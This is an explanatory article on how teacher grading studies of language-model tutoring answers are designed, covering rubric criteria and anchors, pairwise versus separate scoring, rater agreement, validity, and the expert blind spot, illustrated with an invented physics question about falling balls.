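# Using teachers with subject experience to grade language-model answers: rubric design, rater agreement and what the scores measure

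## What is a teacher grading study, and why run one?

A teacher grading study measures how good a language model's answers are for learners. Researchers put the same questions to one or more models, and people who teach the subject score the answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria that describes what earns each score. Typical criteria are technical accuracy (whether the answer is correct by the standards of the subject), expressiveness (how clearly and vividly it is written), usefulness (whether it helps with the learner's or teacher's task) and learner fit (whether its level and vocabulary suit the learner). Companies run these studies to check whether a new version of an AI tutor is better than the old one, and academics run them to compare models from different companies. Expert scoring of this kind is still the most common way to judge whether a chatbot teaches well, according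 to *A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education* (Shin, Li and colleagues, 2026).

Take an invented case. Three physics teachers grade two models' answers to the question why a heavy ball falls no faster than a light one. The answers are for 14-year-olds. Answer A reads:

> Picture a bowling ball and a tennis ball rolling off the same rooftop. You'd bet on the bowling ball to land first, right? But gravity pulls on both balls with exactly the same force, so neither gets a head start. They race down neck and neck, and thud! They hit the ground at the same moment.

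Answer B reads:

> The Earth pulls harder on a heavy ball than on a light one, but the heavy ball also needs more force to gain speed at the same rate because it has more mass. If one ball has twice the mass of the other, the Earth pulls on it twice as hard, and it needs twice the force. The two effects cancel, so both balls speed up equally if air resistance is small enough to ignore.

Answer A is livelier than Answer B, but it wrongly says that gravity pulls equally hard on a bowling ball and a tennis ball. The pull on the bowling ball is roughly a hundred times as strong, because it has roughly a hundred times the mass. If the forces were equal, the bowling ball would gain speed at about a hundredth of the tennis ball's rate and land long after it. Answer A is right that the balls land together, but the reason it gives implies that they wouldn't. Answer B gives the correct reason, but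 few 14-year-olds would find it engaging.

### Why an answer key is not enough

Marking a multiple-choice test takes only an answer key, not three teachers. For the question about the falling balls, though, the key would say something like "they land together", and both answers would pass. A stricter key could also require the correct reason. Graders using it would find the mistake in Answer A, but they still wouldn't know whether a 14-year-old can follow Answer B.

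The older automatic measures have a different weakness. They compare a model's text with a human-written reference. BLEU counts the runs of words that the two share, and BERTScore matches words by similarity of meaning. If the reference contains "The Earth pulls harder on a heavy ball than on a light one," a model that writes "The Earth pulls no harder on a heavy ball than on a light one" keeps every word and adds only one, but gets the physics wrong. Another model might use Galileo's argument that if heavy things fell faster, a light ball tied to a heavy one would slow it down, yet the pair is heavier and should fall faster still, which is a contradiction. This is a good explanation, but it shares hardly any words with the reference. Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* that many replies to the same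 learner can have equal teaching value, so nobody can define a single best one to compare against.

These measures are also easy to game. *The BEA 2023 Shared Task on Generating AI Teacher Responses* (Tack, Kochmar and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which one team found that replying "Hello" to every student got the best result on one part of BERTScore and on a measure that predicts how many upvotes a reply would attract online. Another team raised its upvote score from 0.40 to 0.52 by putting "teacher:" in front of the same replies. Such measures track experts' scores only weakly. Testing what learners have learned would be more direct, but it requires real learners and much more time and money.

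### From questions to scores

A grading study starts with the choice of questions, and its results hold only for similar questions. *ConvoLearn* (2026), a study of science tutoring, used 72 questions from the California curriculum, 30 of them in physics, that its model had not seen in training. Google's *LearnLM* (2024) used 49 scenarios based on use cases from schools and education companies, each with a learning goal, a type of learner and an opening message. The invented study has one question, which is enough to show how the method works but far too few to rank two models.

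Next, the researchers collect the answers, giving every model the same prompt. Tutoring usually runs over many exchanges, so someone has to play the learner. In the *LearnLM* study, experienced tutors did this, first with one model and then with another, for at least ten turns each. It helps to record the exact version of each model, since every model in the LearnLM comparison had a newer version by the time the team published.

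Researchers hide which model wrote each answer so that its reputation doesn't influence the grades. In *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for a graduate admissions test, reviewers saw a student's marked pre-test and two lesson plans labelled A and B. The researchers shuffled the order of the plans for each reviewer.

The rubric has to fix what each score means. On a scale from 1 to 5 for technical accuracy, a 5 might mean "no errors" and a 2 "right conclusion, wrong reason". Descriptions like these are anchors, and without them three teachers can read the same criterion in three ways. Training serves the same end. Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation*, gave their four graders an interactive training document and spoken instructions, then had all four label the same eight dialogues, which came to 544 labels per person. Only after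 checking that the four mostly agreed did the researchers start the main study. (Fleiss' kappa, a statistic on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement, came out at 0.65.)

Graders work alone. If the three physics teachers discuss Answer A before scoring it, one confident teacher can sway the other two, and their agreement no longer reflects three independent opinions. In a large study, no one has time to grade every answer, so researchers give each grader a subset that overlaps with other graders' subsets. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of AI-written learning plans, 31 educators each rated eight of the 38 cases, and each case received between four and eleven ratings.

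Once grading is finished, the researchers check how closely the graders agree, then combine and report the scores. In *ConvoLearn*, a typical study, 31 certified teachers rated dialogues from three models on a 1-to-5 scale. The averages were 3.49 for a small model the researchers had trained, 3.56 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.82 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance. Some studies also combine the criterion scores into an overall satisfaction index, usually a plain or weighted mean. Shin and colleagues warn that raw averages can mislead because they mix the quality of the answers with the strictness of the graders and the difficulty of satisfying each criterion.

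### Scoring one answer, or choosing between two

The physics teachers could either score each answer separately or compare the answers side by side and pick the better one. With separate scores, a teacher might give Answer A a 2 for technical accuracy and a 5 for expressiveness, and Answer B a 5 for accuracy and a 3 for expressiveness.

Scores show where an answer is strong or weak, and they can show that both answers are poor. But one teacher may give a 4 to an answer that another gives a 3. Jurenka and colleagues list scoring answers one at a time as faster and cheaper but harder to calibrate. Having teachers choose between two answers side by side largely avoids this problem, since a strict teacher is strict with both. However, some people favour whichever answer comes first, so researchers shuffle the order, and some also drop graders who nearly always pick the same position. Tack and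 colleagues removed five of their 298 raters for this reason.

What a choice cannot show is how good the winner is. Suppose two of the three teachers pick Answer B. Nobody can tell from that whether B won on accuracy or on learner fit, or whether either answer is fit to hand to a class. More data does not cure this, as the usual way of turning choices into a ranking makes plain. The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a strength, say a and b, and sets the chance that a grader prefers A to B at

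1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If graders prefer A three times out of four, then a − b is about 1.1. The strengths could be 1.1 and 0, or 5.1 and 4, because only the difference enters the formula. A model can therefore rank first because it is excellent or because the others are worse.

Forcing graders to pick a winner can also make similar answers look different. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two language models as judges. On a 10-point scale, their scores for the paired answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on average, with no significant difference overall. The same judges still named winners when they had to choose, and on many near-ties the winner changed when the researchers repeated the comparison. Human teachers may be more consistent, but letting graders declare a tie is an easy remedy either way. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), also about model judges, reports that side-by-side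 comparison amplified small and often unimportant differences in tone and style, which matters when Answer A is in the pair.

Separate scores and pairwise comparisons each have strengths. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested both on synthetic and real data in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. Separate scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underrate a strong model that makes rare, serious errors. Pairwise comparison was better at identifying good models among those with low scores, but it needed more comparisons when ties were common. Google's education studies collect both, which seems sensible when the budget allows.

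### Reliability and validity

Scores from a grading study can lack reliability or validity, two terms from educational testing. Reliability is how consistent scores would be if the researchers repeated the grading with other graders or on another day. The chapter *Validity* in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), the American testing profession's rulebook, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. By that definition, no rubric is valid in general. For example, teachers' scores might be good evidence that an answer is correct but poor evidence that a 14-year-old will learn from it.

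Scores can be reliable without being valid. Suppose the three teachers are working quickly through a long list. Answer A sounds confident and ends on a true statement, so all three give it a 5 for technical accuracy, and they do the same a month later. Their agreement is perfect, but the scores don't measure technical accuracy, because the teachers based them on the answer's tone and last line.

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports a similar result in real data, from language models that rated people's symptoms of depression. The ratings of the separate symptoms were highly consistent with one another (a median of 0.91 on Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is the maximum). But the consistency of a rater's symptom scores had almost no relation to how well that rater distinguished depressed people from others (a correlation of 0.02). A model could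 form one general impression of a person, right or wrong, and score every symptom to match. Raters whose scores stayed steady when the researchers reworded the task did tend to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.71). Consistency is therefore worth checking, but a high figure is not evidence of validity until someone has compared the scores with something outside them.

### A short history, 2022 to 2025

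The models in these early studies are long out of date. Their designs are still in use.

*The AI Teacher Test* (Tack and Piech, 2022) was the first attempt at such a test. Tack and Piech took 52 moments from online English lessons and had two models, Blender and GPT-3, write the teacher's next line. They then asked 120 people from the crowdwork site Prolific to compare the replies in pairs and choose which was more likely to come from a teacher, which showed a better understanding of the student, and which helped the student more. The human teacher beat both models on all three questions, most clearly on helping. The raters did not have to be teachers.

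For the 2023 competition, a year later, Tack and colleagues recruited 298 raters who worked in education and asked them the same three questions about the three best entries, all built on GPT-3 or later models. This time the result was reversed, and all three entries ranked above the human teacher. Better models are probably part of the explanation, but the raters had also changed, and some of them remarked that the teacher's typos and lower-case chat style looked unprofessional. The study cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of different raters.

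Expert panels were small in those years, often fewer than ten people, and Google then scaled them up. Jurenka and colleagues had education experts rate conversations turn by turn, as a whole and side by side. The experts preferred Google's specially trained tutor to its ordinary model on four of five questions and saw no difference in accuracy. At the end of 2024, *LearnLM* reported 10,192 expert assessments of 2,360 conversations, with about three experts assessing each pair. On average, the experts preferred Google's model to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Gemini model it came from. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) used a still more competitive format, in which 206 experts judged 1,333 blind match-ups.

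In each of these studies, the model that Google was promoting came first. Hiding the names keeps graders from favouring a company, but it doesn't remove any bias that came from Google's staff choosing the scenarios and writing the rubric. There is also no common rubric yet for others to use instead. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) still describes the field's criteria as fragmented, so a 4 for usefulness in one study may not mean the same as a 4 in another.

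## Which teachers are qualified to grade?

Grading the two answers about falling balls requires knowledge of physics, how pupils learn and misunderstand it, and the particular 14-year-olds who will read the answers. A teacher can have some of this knowledge without the rest. An engineer in their first year of teaching knows the physics but may not know what confuses beginners. An experienced physics teacher from another country may know both but not what this class covered last term.

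In *Those Who Understand*, the educational psychologist Shulman (1986) distinguished knowing a subject from knowing how to teach it. Content knowledge is knowledge of the subject itself, and Shulman held that a teacher must understand why something is so and what would give grounds to doubt it. Pedagogical content knowledge is subject knowledge in the form that teaching needs. It covers the analogies, examples and explanations that make a topic comprehensible, what makes the topic easy or hard, and the ideas that pupils of different ages bring to it. In *Knowledge and Teaching*, Shulman (1987) set out seven categories of teachers' knowledge, including a separate one for knowledge of learners.

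Graders need content knowledge to judge technical accuracy. To mark Answer A down, a grader has to know why the balls land together, not just that they do.

Judging an answer's usefulness depends more on pedagogical content knowledge. A pupil who expects the heavy ball to land first may reason correctly that the Earth pulls harder on it, but miss that it is also harder to speed up. Answer A denies that the Earth pulls harder on the heavy ball and never mentions that the ball is harder to speed up. Answer B includes both points. A physicist who has never taught would see that A contains an error, but a good teacher would also see that the error concerns exactly what the pupil needed help with.

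A grader has to know the learners to score learner fit. Answer B uses the word "mass" without explaining it, which would confuse only a class that hasn't studied mass. Scoring expressiveness requires the least expertise, since any careful reader can tell that Answer A is livelier.

### Teachers and crowd workers

Researchers who want grades quickly often hire crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks through websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested whether such workers could stand in for teachers. They took 200 prompts from Reddit, each with a story a user had written, and had GPT-2, a 2019 language model, write stories from the same prompts. Crowd workers and three English teachers scored the stories from 1 to 5 on four criteria, with three people scoring each story.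 Nobody told the graders that a machine had written some of the stories.

| Average score | Teachers: human stories | Teachers: GPT-2 stories | Crowd workers: human stories | Crowd workers: GPT-2 stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
| Coherence | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 |
| Likability | 3.69 | 2.96 | 3.37 to 3.73 | 3.42 |
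| Grammar | 4.50 | 4.56 | 3.86 to 4.00 | 3.94 |

The crowd workers' scores for human stories are given as ranges because the researchers ran that task on three days, with new workers each time. GPT-2's stories often strayed from the prompt, and the teachers gave them lower relevance scores, but the crowd workers barely noticed. On one of the three days, their average relevance score for human stories was only 0.02 points higher than for GPT-2's.

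Expertise probably explains only part of the difference between teachers and workers. Each teacher scored 400 stories and needed 10 to 20 to settle on a standard, while most workers scored only one or two. Many workers also rushed. Across the experiments, about 42% of ratings came from people who typically spent less than 40 seconds on a story. And when workers saw a human story and a GPT-2 story side by side, they did score GPT-2 lower for relevance (2.70 against 3.49). So the teachers' advantage came partly from practice and a steady standard, which researchers could also give to other graders.

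The teachers had read the human stories a week before GPT-2's, which might have made GPT-2's look worse. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) reversed the order and, in a further test with different teachers, mixed the two kinds of story. Certified English teachers still preferred the human stories, though the difference in grammar was unclear. Teachers also weren't much more expensive than crowd workers. Karpinska and colleagues put the cost of grading 200 stories at $144 with crowd workers, $187.50 with teachers they knew and $262.50 with teachers hired through the freelance site Upwork. The Upwork teachers reached the same verdict.

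Models have improved since GPT-2, so graders now have to find subtler faults. Two newer comparisons suggest that the choice of grader still matters, though both concern emotional support rather than school subjects. In one of them, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowd workers' ratings agreed only weakly with experts' (the median weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.33). The crowd workers also gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy.

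*What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared lay people with trained experts as graders of language models' support. On the quality that drew the most agreement, two experts reached a weighted kappa of 0.80, while agreement among lay people was only 0.27 on a related statistic. Agreement between the lay people's mean score and the experts' mean was higher, at 0.53, so averaging the scores of several non-experts can evidently recover some of an expert's judgement. But averaging can't supply knowledge that none of them has. If three people all believe that gravity pulls equally on every ball, their mean score for Answer A's accuracy will be 5.

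The gap also depends on the criterion. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, cites evidence that crowd workers judge form more than content, and repeats advice to have experts judge usefulness. Similarly, *Beyond Correctness* (Ippisch, Herklotz and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies of feedback for students. Students praised the clarity and tone of models' feedback, though some found it incomplete, while experts kept finding problems with its correctness. Crowd workers could probably score the falling-ball answers for expressiveness, but the savings would not justify using them for the other three criteria.

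### The expert blind spot

Expertise in physics is not enough to qualify a grader, because people who know a subject well often misjudge what beginners find hard, a tendency known as the expert blind spot.

*Expert Blind Spot* (Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali, 2001) describes a study in which 105 teachers ranked mathematics problems by how hard their students would find them. Some problems were bare equations, such as 4x + 3 = 23. Others put the same kind of question into words, such as "Four tickets and a £3 booking fee cost £23. How much is one ticket?" (Both examples are invented.) High-school teachers expected the equations to be easiest, because a student has to translate a story into an equation before solving it. But students who had finished a year of algebra solved over half of the verbal problems and less than 30% of the equations.

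Middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics, predicted this. They expected students to find their own ways of solving the story problems without symbols. Their ranking of the six problem types had a correlation of 0.73 with the students' results, where 1 would mean the same order, while the high-school teachers' ranking had a correlation of 0.

The two groups of teachers also taught different ages, so the mathematics they had studied may not explain the difference between them. *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers* helps separate the two explanations because its 48 participants were all training to teach in secondary schools. Those who had studied more advanced mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems. This held regardless of the participants' course or teaching plans.

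A grader with the same blind spot might prefer a third answer about the falling balls: "a = F/m = mg/m = g, so the mass cancels." This is correct and, for anyone fluent in algebra, a complete explanation. A physicist could sincerely give it a 5 for learner fit, even though many 14-year-olds would not understand it.

Sadler and Sonnert (2016), in *Understanding Misconceptions*, measured how well science teachers know their students' difficulties. They gave 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 American middle-school teachers and 9,556 of their students. The teachers had to pick the right answer and the wrong answer that students would choose most often. One question asked what happens to the wax when a candle burns. The wax turns into invisible gases, but 59% of students thought that it all melted and dripped to the bottom of the holder. Twelve questions had a popular wrong answer like this.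 On those, teachers chose the right answer 82.5% of the time but identified the popular wrong answer only 42.7% of the time.

On those twelve questions, students gained 0.56 standard deviations over the year if their teacher knew both the science and the misconception, 0.40 if the teacher knew only the science, and 0.37 if the teacher didn't know the science, so knowing the right answer made almost no difference by itself. Chen, Sonnert and colleagues (2020) report in *The impact of high school life science teachers’ subject matter knowledge* that in biology, too, teachers' ability to predict the common wrong answer was associated with better results than knowing the right one. Neither study was an experiment, so teachers who know the misconceptions may be better teachers in other ways. Even so, a grader who can't say what students get wrong seems poorly placed to judge whether an explanation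 will help them.

### What classroom experience adds

Teachers have more than subject expertise, because they mark homework every week and see what goes wrong. This experience and their training seem to help. The middle-school teachers' accurate ranking is one sign, and Nathan and colleagues describe another, from case studies of six English teachers who all knew literature well. When choosing books for an imagined ninth-grade class, the three with no teacher training picked mostly literary classics (72% of their choices), while the three with training picked mostly books written for teenagers (78%).

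But experience only partly corrects the blind spot. The high-school teachers in the algebra study had it even though they taught classes of their own. Sadler and Sonnert's teachers had taught middle-school physical science for ten years on average, yet they missed more than half of the popular misconceptions. Knowledge of one topic was also a poor guide to knowledge of another. Sadler and Sonnert found that knowing electrical circuits well, including what students get wrong about them, had little to do with teaching chemical reactions well. Fifteen years of teaching physics is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds that a teacher can grade answers on a particular topic. It would take ten minutes to ask each candidate why the balls land together and what wrong explanation students most often give.

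Experienced teachers' comments may show what they notice better than their scores do. *Boundary Conditions for LLM-Generated Feedback in Primary Writing* (Zhang, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) used 56 stories and persuasive essays that Australian Year 5 pupils, aged about 10, had submitted to an online tutoring programme. Each piece already had feedback from a tutor, and the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write feedback too. Four English specialists, two from primary and two from secondary teaching, scored both sets of feedback on six criteria without knowing which was which.

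The tutors scored higher than the model on all six criteria, by between 0.07 points out of 5 for clarity and 0.43 for helpfulness. None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for six comparisons, but the abstract reports higher ratings for tutors overall without mentioning this. The specialists' comments are more informative. They noted nine cases where the model's feedback was specific but wrong, such as criticism of capital letters that the pupil had used correctly, and only one such case from a tutor. They also noted nine cases where a tutor's wording was too advanced or dense, and only one from the model. A careful reader could have caught the mistake about capitals, but it takes some experience with 10-year-olds to realise that the word "denote" will confuse them.

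Only one specialist scored each piece, so the study could not show whether primary and secondary teachers judge the same feedback differently.

### When the model knows more than the grader

On many topics, a current model's answers draw on more knowledge than the teacher grading them has. In *Partnering with AI* (Scholz, Singla and colleagues, 2025), eight German computer science teachers judged a model's feedback on programming exercises. The feedback included a way for a strong student to take a task further, and a teacher with 18 years' experience said, as praise, "I would not have any idea how the student could extend [the task]". Checking an idea is often easier than coming up with it, but a teacher who couldn't have thought of the extension might also miss a flaw in it.

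Graders sometimes miss an error because they believe it themselves. When the teachers in Sadler and Sonnert's study got a question wrong, most chose the same wrong answer as their students.

Using three graders helps less than one might hope. On the questions with popular misconceptions, teachers got the science wrong 17.5% of the time. If three teachers' gaps were independent, at least two of the three would be wrong on about 8% of questions:

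3 × 0.175² × 0.825 + 0.175³ ≈ 0.08.

The real figure is probably higher, because a popular misconception is one that several teachers are likely to share.

Graders can also fail to look for errors they know enough to catch. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) followed ten experts as they tested a system that answers questions about research papers. All ten compared its answers with the papers, but only one deliberately checked whether its citations were correct. The others came across false ones by accident. When crowd workers grade poorly, it can be hard to tell whether they lacked knowledge or rushed. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) examined cases where workers and a model judge had scored an answer differently, and tended to favor the model's score. The researchers suspected that the workers had known too little about the topic or spent too little time.

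Students are unlikely to catch errors that teachers miss. Ippisch and colleagues cite evidence that feedback is especially harmful when it tells students that a wrong answer is right, because they find this kind of mistake harder to detect.

One remedy is to give graders a reference solution. For the question about falling balls, it could give the reasoning in Answer B and warn graders about answers that claim the forces are equal. A teacher who had forgotten some mechanics would then catch the error in Answer A. The reference is only for checking facts, so an answer that used Galileo's argument instead should not lose marks.

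Graders also need time, and researchers should check that they use it. Karpinska and colleagues found Mechanical Turk's own timings misleading because workers open several tasks at once. One worker's recorded average was 360 seconds per story, but the actual average was 22. Having graders answer the question themselves first can also slow them down. Scholz and colleagues asked teachers what feedback they would give before showing them the model's, mainly to reduce bias, but this also makes graders think the problem through.

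A third option is to have a physicist check technical accuracy and classroom teachers score the other criteria. It then matters little if the physicist misjudges what 14-year-olds find easy, because the teachers assess that. But usefulness depends partly on accuracy, so teachers who haven't noticed the error in Answer A may call it very useful. To avoid this, they could score expressiveness first, then read the physicist's verdict, then score usefulness.

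Whichever remedy researchers choose, they can test it by adding answers with known mistakes to the real ones. If the graders catch the mistakes in only six of ten such answers, an average of 4.8 for technical accuracy on the real answers would be hard to trust.

### What a report should say about its graders

Readers can't judge graders' qualifications if a report just says "expert graders". Karpinska and colleagues surveyed 45 papers from 2018 to 2020 that had used Mechanical Turk to evaluate generated text. Of these, 32 didn't report the workers' qualifications, 35 didn't report their pay and 14 didn't give the number of graders. The word "expert" can also cover very different levels of experience. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), the experts who scored responses for a mathematics tutoring study were four undergraduates and four PhD students,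 with an average of 35 months' tutoring experience. They may have been good graders, but many readers would assume that "experts" meant qualified teachers.

Scholz and colleagues set a better example by listing each teacher's years of experience (from 2 to 20), grades taught and region of Germany, as well as the pay, which was €40 for a 90-minute session. Pay is worth reporting because graders paid a fixed sum per answer earn more by hurrying.

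How teachers are recruited and their ties to the researchers also matter. Karpinska and colleagues found their first three teachers through personal contacts, which is one reason the repeat with teachers from Upwork is valuable. Zhang and colleagues disclose that their four specialists came from the partner organisation, whose tutors had written half of the feedback being compared. The specialists had also helped to write the rubric. They didn't know which feedback came from the tutors, but people who know an organisation's house style may recognise it and may also think it the right way to give feedback.

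For the invented physics study, a short paragraph would be enough:

Three physics teachers with 4, 11 and 19 years of experience teaching the subject graded the answers. Each has taught it to 14-year-olds within the past two years. We recruited them through a teachers' association and paid them £30 an hour. We had not worked with them before. Before grading, all three correctly explained why the balls land together, and two named the most common wrong explanation.

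## How is a rubric for model answers built?

The first step in building a rubric is to define what each criterion covers and what it leaves out. Otherwise, even qualified teachers can give the same answer different scores because they interpret a criterion differently. Researchers also interpret criteria differently. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* cites a study that found "fluency" used for 15 different criteria across 165 papers on generated text.

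It also helps to decide what graders should compare an answer with. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran a human evaluation, distinguishes between qualities that graders can judge from the text alone and those they must judge against the input or an outside reference. Of the four criteria, teachers can judge only expressiveness from the text alone.

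### The four criteria

Technical accuracy means that everything the answer states or clearly implies is correct by the standards of the subject. It doesn't depend on how much the answer explains, so "They land together" is accurate even though it doesn't say why. Simplifications are borderline cases. Answer A doesn't mention air resistance, and in real air a tennis ball dropped from a 10-metre roof would still be about half a metre up when the bowling ball landed. Calling this omission an error would be harsh, because school physics routinely ignores air. A reasonable rule is to take one point off an otherwise correct answer that leaves out a condition it depends on. Answer B states the condition, so it loses no points.

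Expressiveness is how clear and vivid the writing is. Graders should ignore whether the answer is true and whether its words are too hard for a 14-year-old, because other criteria cover both. For example, "Gravity is a fair referee who gives every ball the same push" is vivid but wrong, so it should score high on expressiveness and low on accuracy. An answer can also be clear but dull, like Answer B. Without a rule for such cases, one teacher might give it a 5 for clarity and another a 2 for dullness. This criterion is probably the hardest to define precisely. In *MATRI* (2026), a study of a maternal health assistant, medical experts agreed much less about communication quality than about correctness.

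Usefulness is whether the answer helps with the learner's or teacher's task. The rubric has to name that task, which here is being able to explain why the balls land together. The score could change completely for a different task, since a teacher might use Answer A in an exercise where pupils look for the mistake. Usefulness doesn't include whether the grader enjoyed the answer. The score is borderline when a pupil's homework is to work out the reason alone. Answer B would finish the homework but leave the pupil nothing to work out, so graders need to know whether the task is to get the homework done or to learn from it.

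Learner fit is whether the level, vocabulary and amount of help suit the intended learner. It differs from general readability because the same formula can suit a university student but not a younger learner. The rubric should describe the learner, for example "aged 14, has met forces and speed, has not used F = ma". Otherwise each teacher will picture their own class. One unexplained word, such as "mass" in Answer B, is a borderline case. A teacher might deduct a point for it and would deduct more for several.

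These anchors put the definitions on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Criterion | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical accuracy | The conclusion is false | The conclusion and main reason are right, but a lesser claim is wrong | Nothing is false, and the answer names any condition it depends on |
| Expressiveness | A reader has to hunt for the point | Clear but plain | Clear, with an image or example that makes the idea easy to picture |
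| Usefulness | The learner still can't explain why, or learns a wrong explanation | The learner can give part of the explanation | The learner can explain why and apply the idea to a new case |
| Learner fit | The learner can't follow it, or finds it childish | The learner can follow it with a teacher's help | The learner can follow it alone |

Graders give a 2 or a 4 to answers that fall between two descriptions. Some answers in this study will reach the right conclusion but give a wrong main reason, and these get a 2 for technical accuracy.

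The anchors describe the answer or what a learner could do with it. Labels such as "poor", "fair" and "excellent" would leave each teacher to decide what excellent means. *LH-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents that turn design files into code, offers some evidence that concrete anchors improve agreement. Its first rubric, written by a language model, had levels from "Inadequate" to "Expert". Domain experts then wrote a second one with boundaries that a judge could check in the record of the agent's work, such as whether it had created one file before starting the next stage. Judges agreed more closely when using the second rubric (kappa rose by 0.15). But the experts had also cut the criteria from eight to four, so the better anchors may explain only part of the increase.

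### Scoring the two answers

| | Technical accuracy | Expressiveness | Usefulness | Learner fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer A | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Answer B | 5 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Answer A reaches the right conclusion for the wrong reason, so it scores 2 for accuracy under the special rule. The rooftop and the thud make it easy to picture, and any 14-year-old could follow it. But it would teach a wrong explanation to any pupil who believed it, so it scores 1 for usefulness.

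Answer B has no mistakes and mentions air resistance. It is clear but plain. A pupil who followed it could work out what happens to a ball three times as heavy, so it gets a 5 for usefulness, though a strict teacher might give it a 4 because it doesn't explain why mass makes a ball harder to speed up. It loses a point on learner fit for using the word "mass".

### Where the criteria overlap

Answer A loses marks twice for its false claim about gravity, once for accuracy and once for usefulness. Usefulness also overlaps with the other criteria, because an answer that is muddled or too advanced gives a pupil little help. Expressiveness and learner fit overlap too, since an answer that is clear to a physics teacher may not be clear to a pupil.

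Some studies avoid double counting by merging criteria. In *AI University* (2025), a study of an engineering course assistant, graders chose between two models' responses in a single verdict that covered both technical correctness and usefulness for deep understanding. But readers can't tell from that verdict which of the two qualities decided it.

Teachers could also score usefulness as if everything in the answer were true. Answer A might then get a 3, but it would be odd to report that a false explanation is fairly useful. If the overlap causes trouble, it seems better to score only whether the answer covers what the pupil needs for the explanation. Answer A would still score low, but for what it omits rather than for its false claim.

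Researchers can test how far criteria overlap. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied two methods to model judges, and both work just as well on teachers. The simpler method is to correlate the scores on different criteria. When GPT-3.5 scored summaries, most of its scores for different qualities, such as fluency and relevance, were much more closely correlated than human experts' scores were. A high correlation doesn't prove that a grader is confusing the criteria, because a model that gets its physics right may also write well, and then even perfect graders would produce correlated scores.

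The second method avoids this problem by damaging one quality of a text and checking which scores change. Hu and colleagues designed 18 kinds of damage, including spelling mistakes, swapped sentences and changed facts, and applied them to 1,000 texts. For the physics study, the researchers could take ten correct answers and insert one false statement into each, keeping the style the same. Suppose the average score for technical accuracy then fell from 4.8 to 2.1, and the average for expressiveness from 3.4 to 2.7. Unless the drop in expressiveness was due to chance, it would show that the teachers were letting factual errors affect their scores for style.

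Before grading starts, the researchers should write down which scores the inserted mistakes ought to change, since a lower usefulness score would be legitimate under the definition above. No teacher should see both versions of an answer, because the inserted mistake would then stand out. Each teacher can grade five damaged answers and the undamaged versions of the other five.

### One score, several scores or a checklist

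The simplest rubric has no separate criteria, and graders give each answer one overall score. This is quick and lets a teacher weigh everything together, but the model's developers couldn't tell from a 3 for Answer A whether to fix the physics or the prose. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call this type holistic in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models. Rubrics that score several qualities separately are analytic, and those that break quality into yes/no questions are atomic.

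An atomic version of technical accuracy might have three questions. Does the answer state that the Earth pulls harder on the heavy ball? Does it state that the heavy ball needs more force to speed up at the same rate? Does it state that these effects cancel? Answer B passes all three and Answer A fails all three, so teachers would have little room to disagree. The survey reports one study in which a yes/no checklist substantially increased agreement between people. *RubricsTree* (2026), which evaluates health assistants, found a similar benefit for an automated grader. The grader agreed with clinical experts much more when it used a tree of yes/no questions than when it used a set of general principles (a kappa of 0.79 against 0.43).

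However, an answer built on Galileo's argument would wrongly fail all three questions, and an answer that listed the facts without connecting them could pass. The survey cites a finding that, on tasks where completeness mattered, judges who gave one overall score using a detailed rubric did better than judges who worked through small items, because omissions were harder to notice one item at a time. Yes/no questions seem best for facts that any good answer must get right. Expressiveness and learner fit come in degrees, so a scale suits them better.

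### How many levels

A rubric with more levels can record finer differences, but only if graders can see them. With three levels for technical accuracy, Answer A might get the same score as an answer claiming that the heavy ball lands first. Teachers using a ten-level scale would have to decide whether Answer B's prose is a 6 or a 7. Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?* says that consistency between graders falls as the number of levels rises.

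The best number of levels can differ between criteria. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use what they remember about a user, compared several scales using three model judges. The five-point scale gave the highest exact agreement for two criteria. For another criterion, the benchmark used three levels (failure, partial success and success) because finer distinctions had been hard to validate in a pilot. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes switching some criteria from five levels to yes/no while writing the level descriptions, because even experts couldn't apply five levels accurately.

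Trying to write a description of each level is an easy way to check whether graders could tell the levels apart. If nobody can describe a 4 except as "better than a 3", graders probably won't be able to recognise one. The physics rubric describes only 1, 3 and 5, so a pilot should check whether teachers use 2 and 4 consistently. Any criterion where they don't should have three levels.

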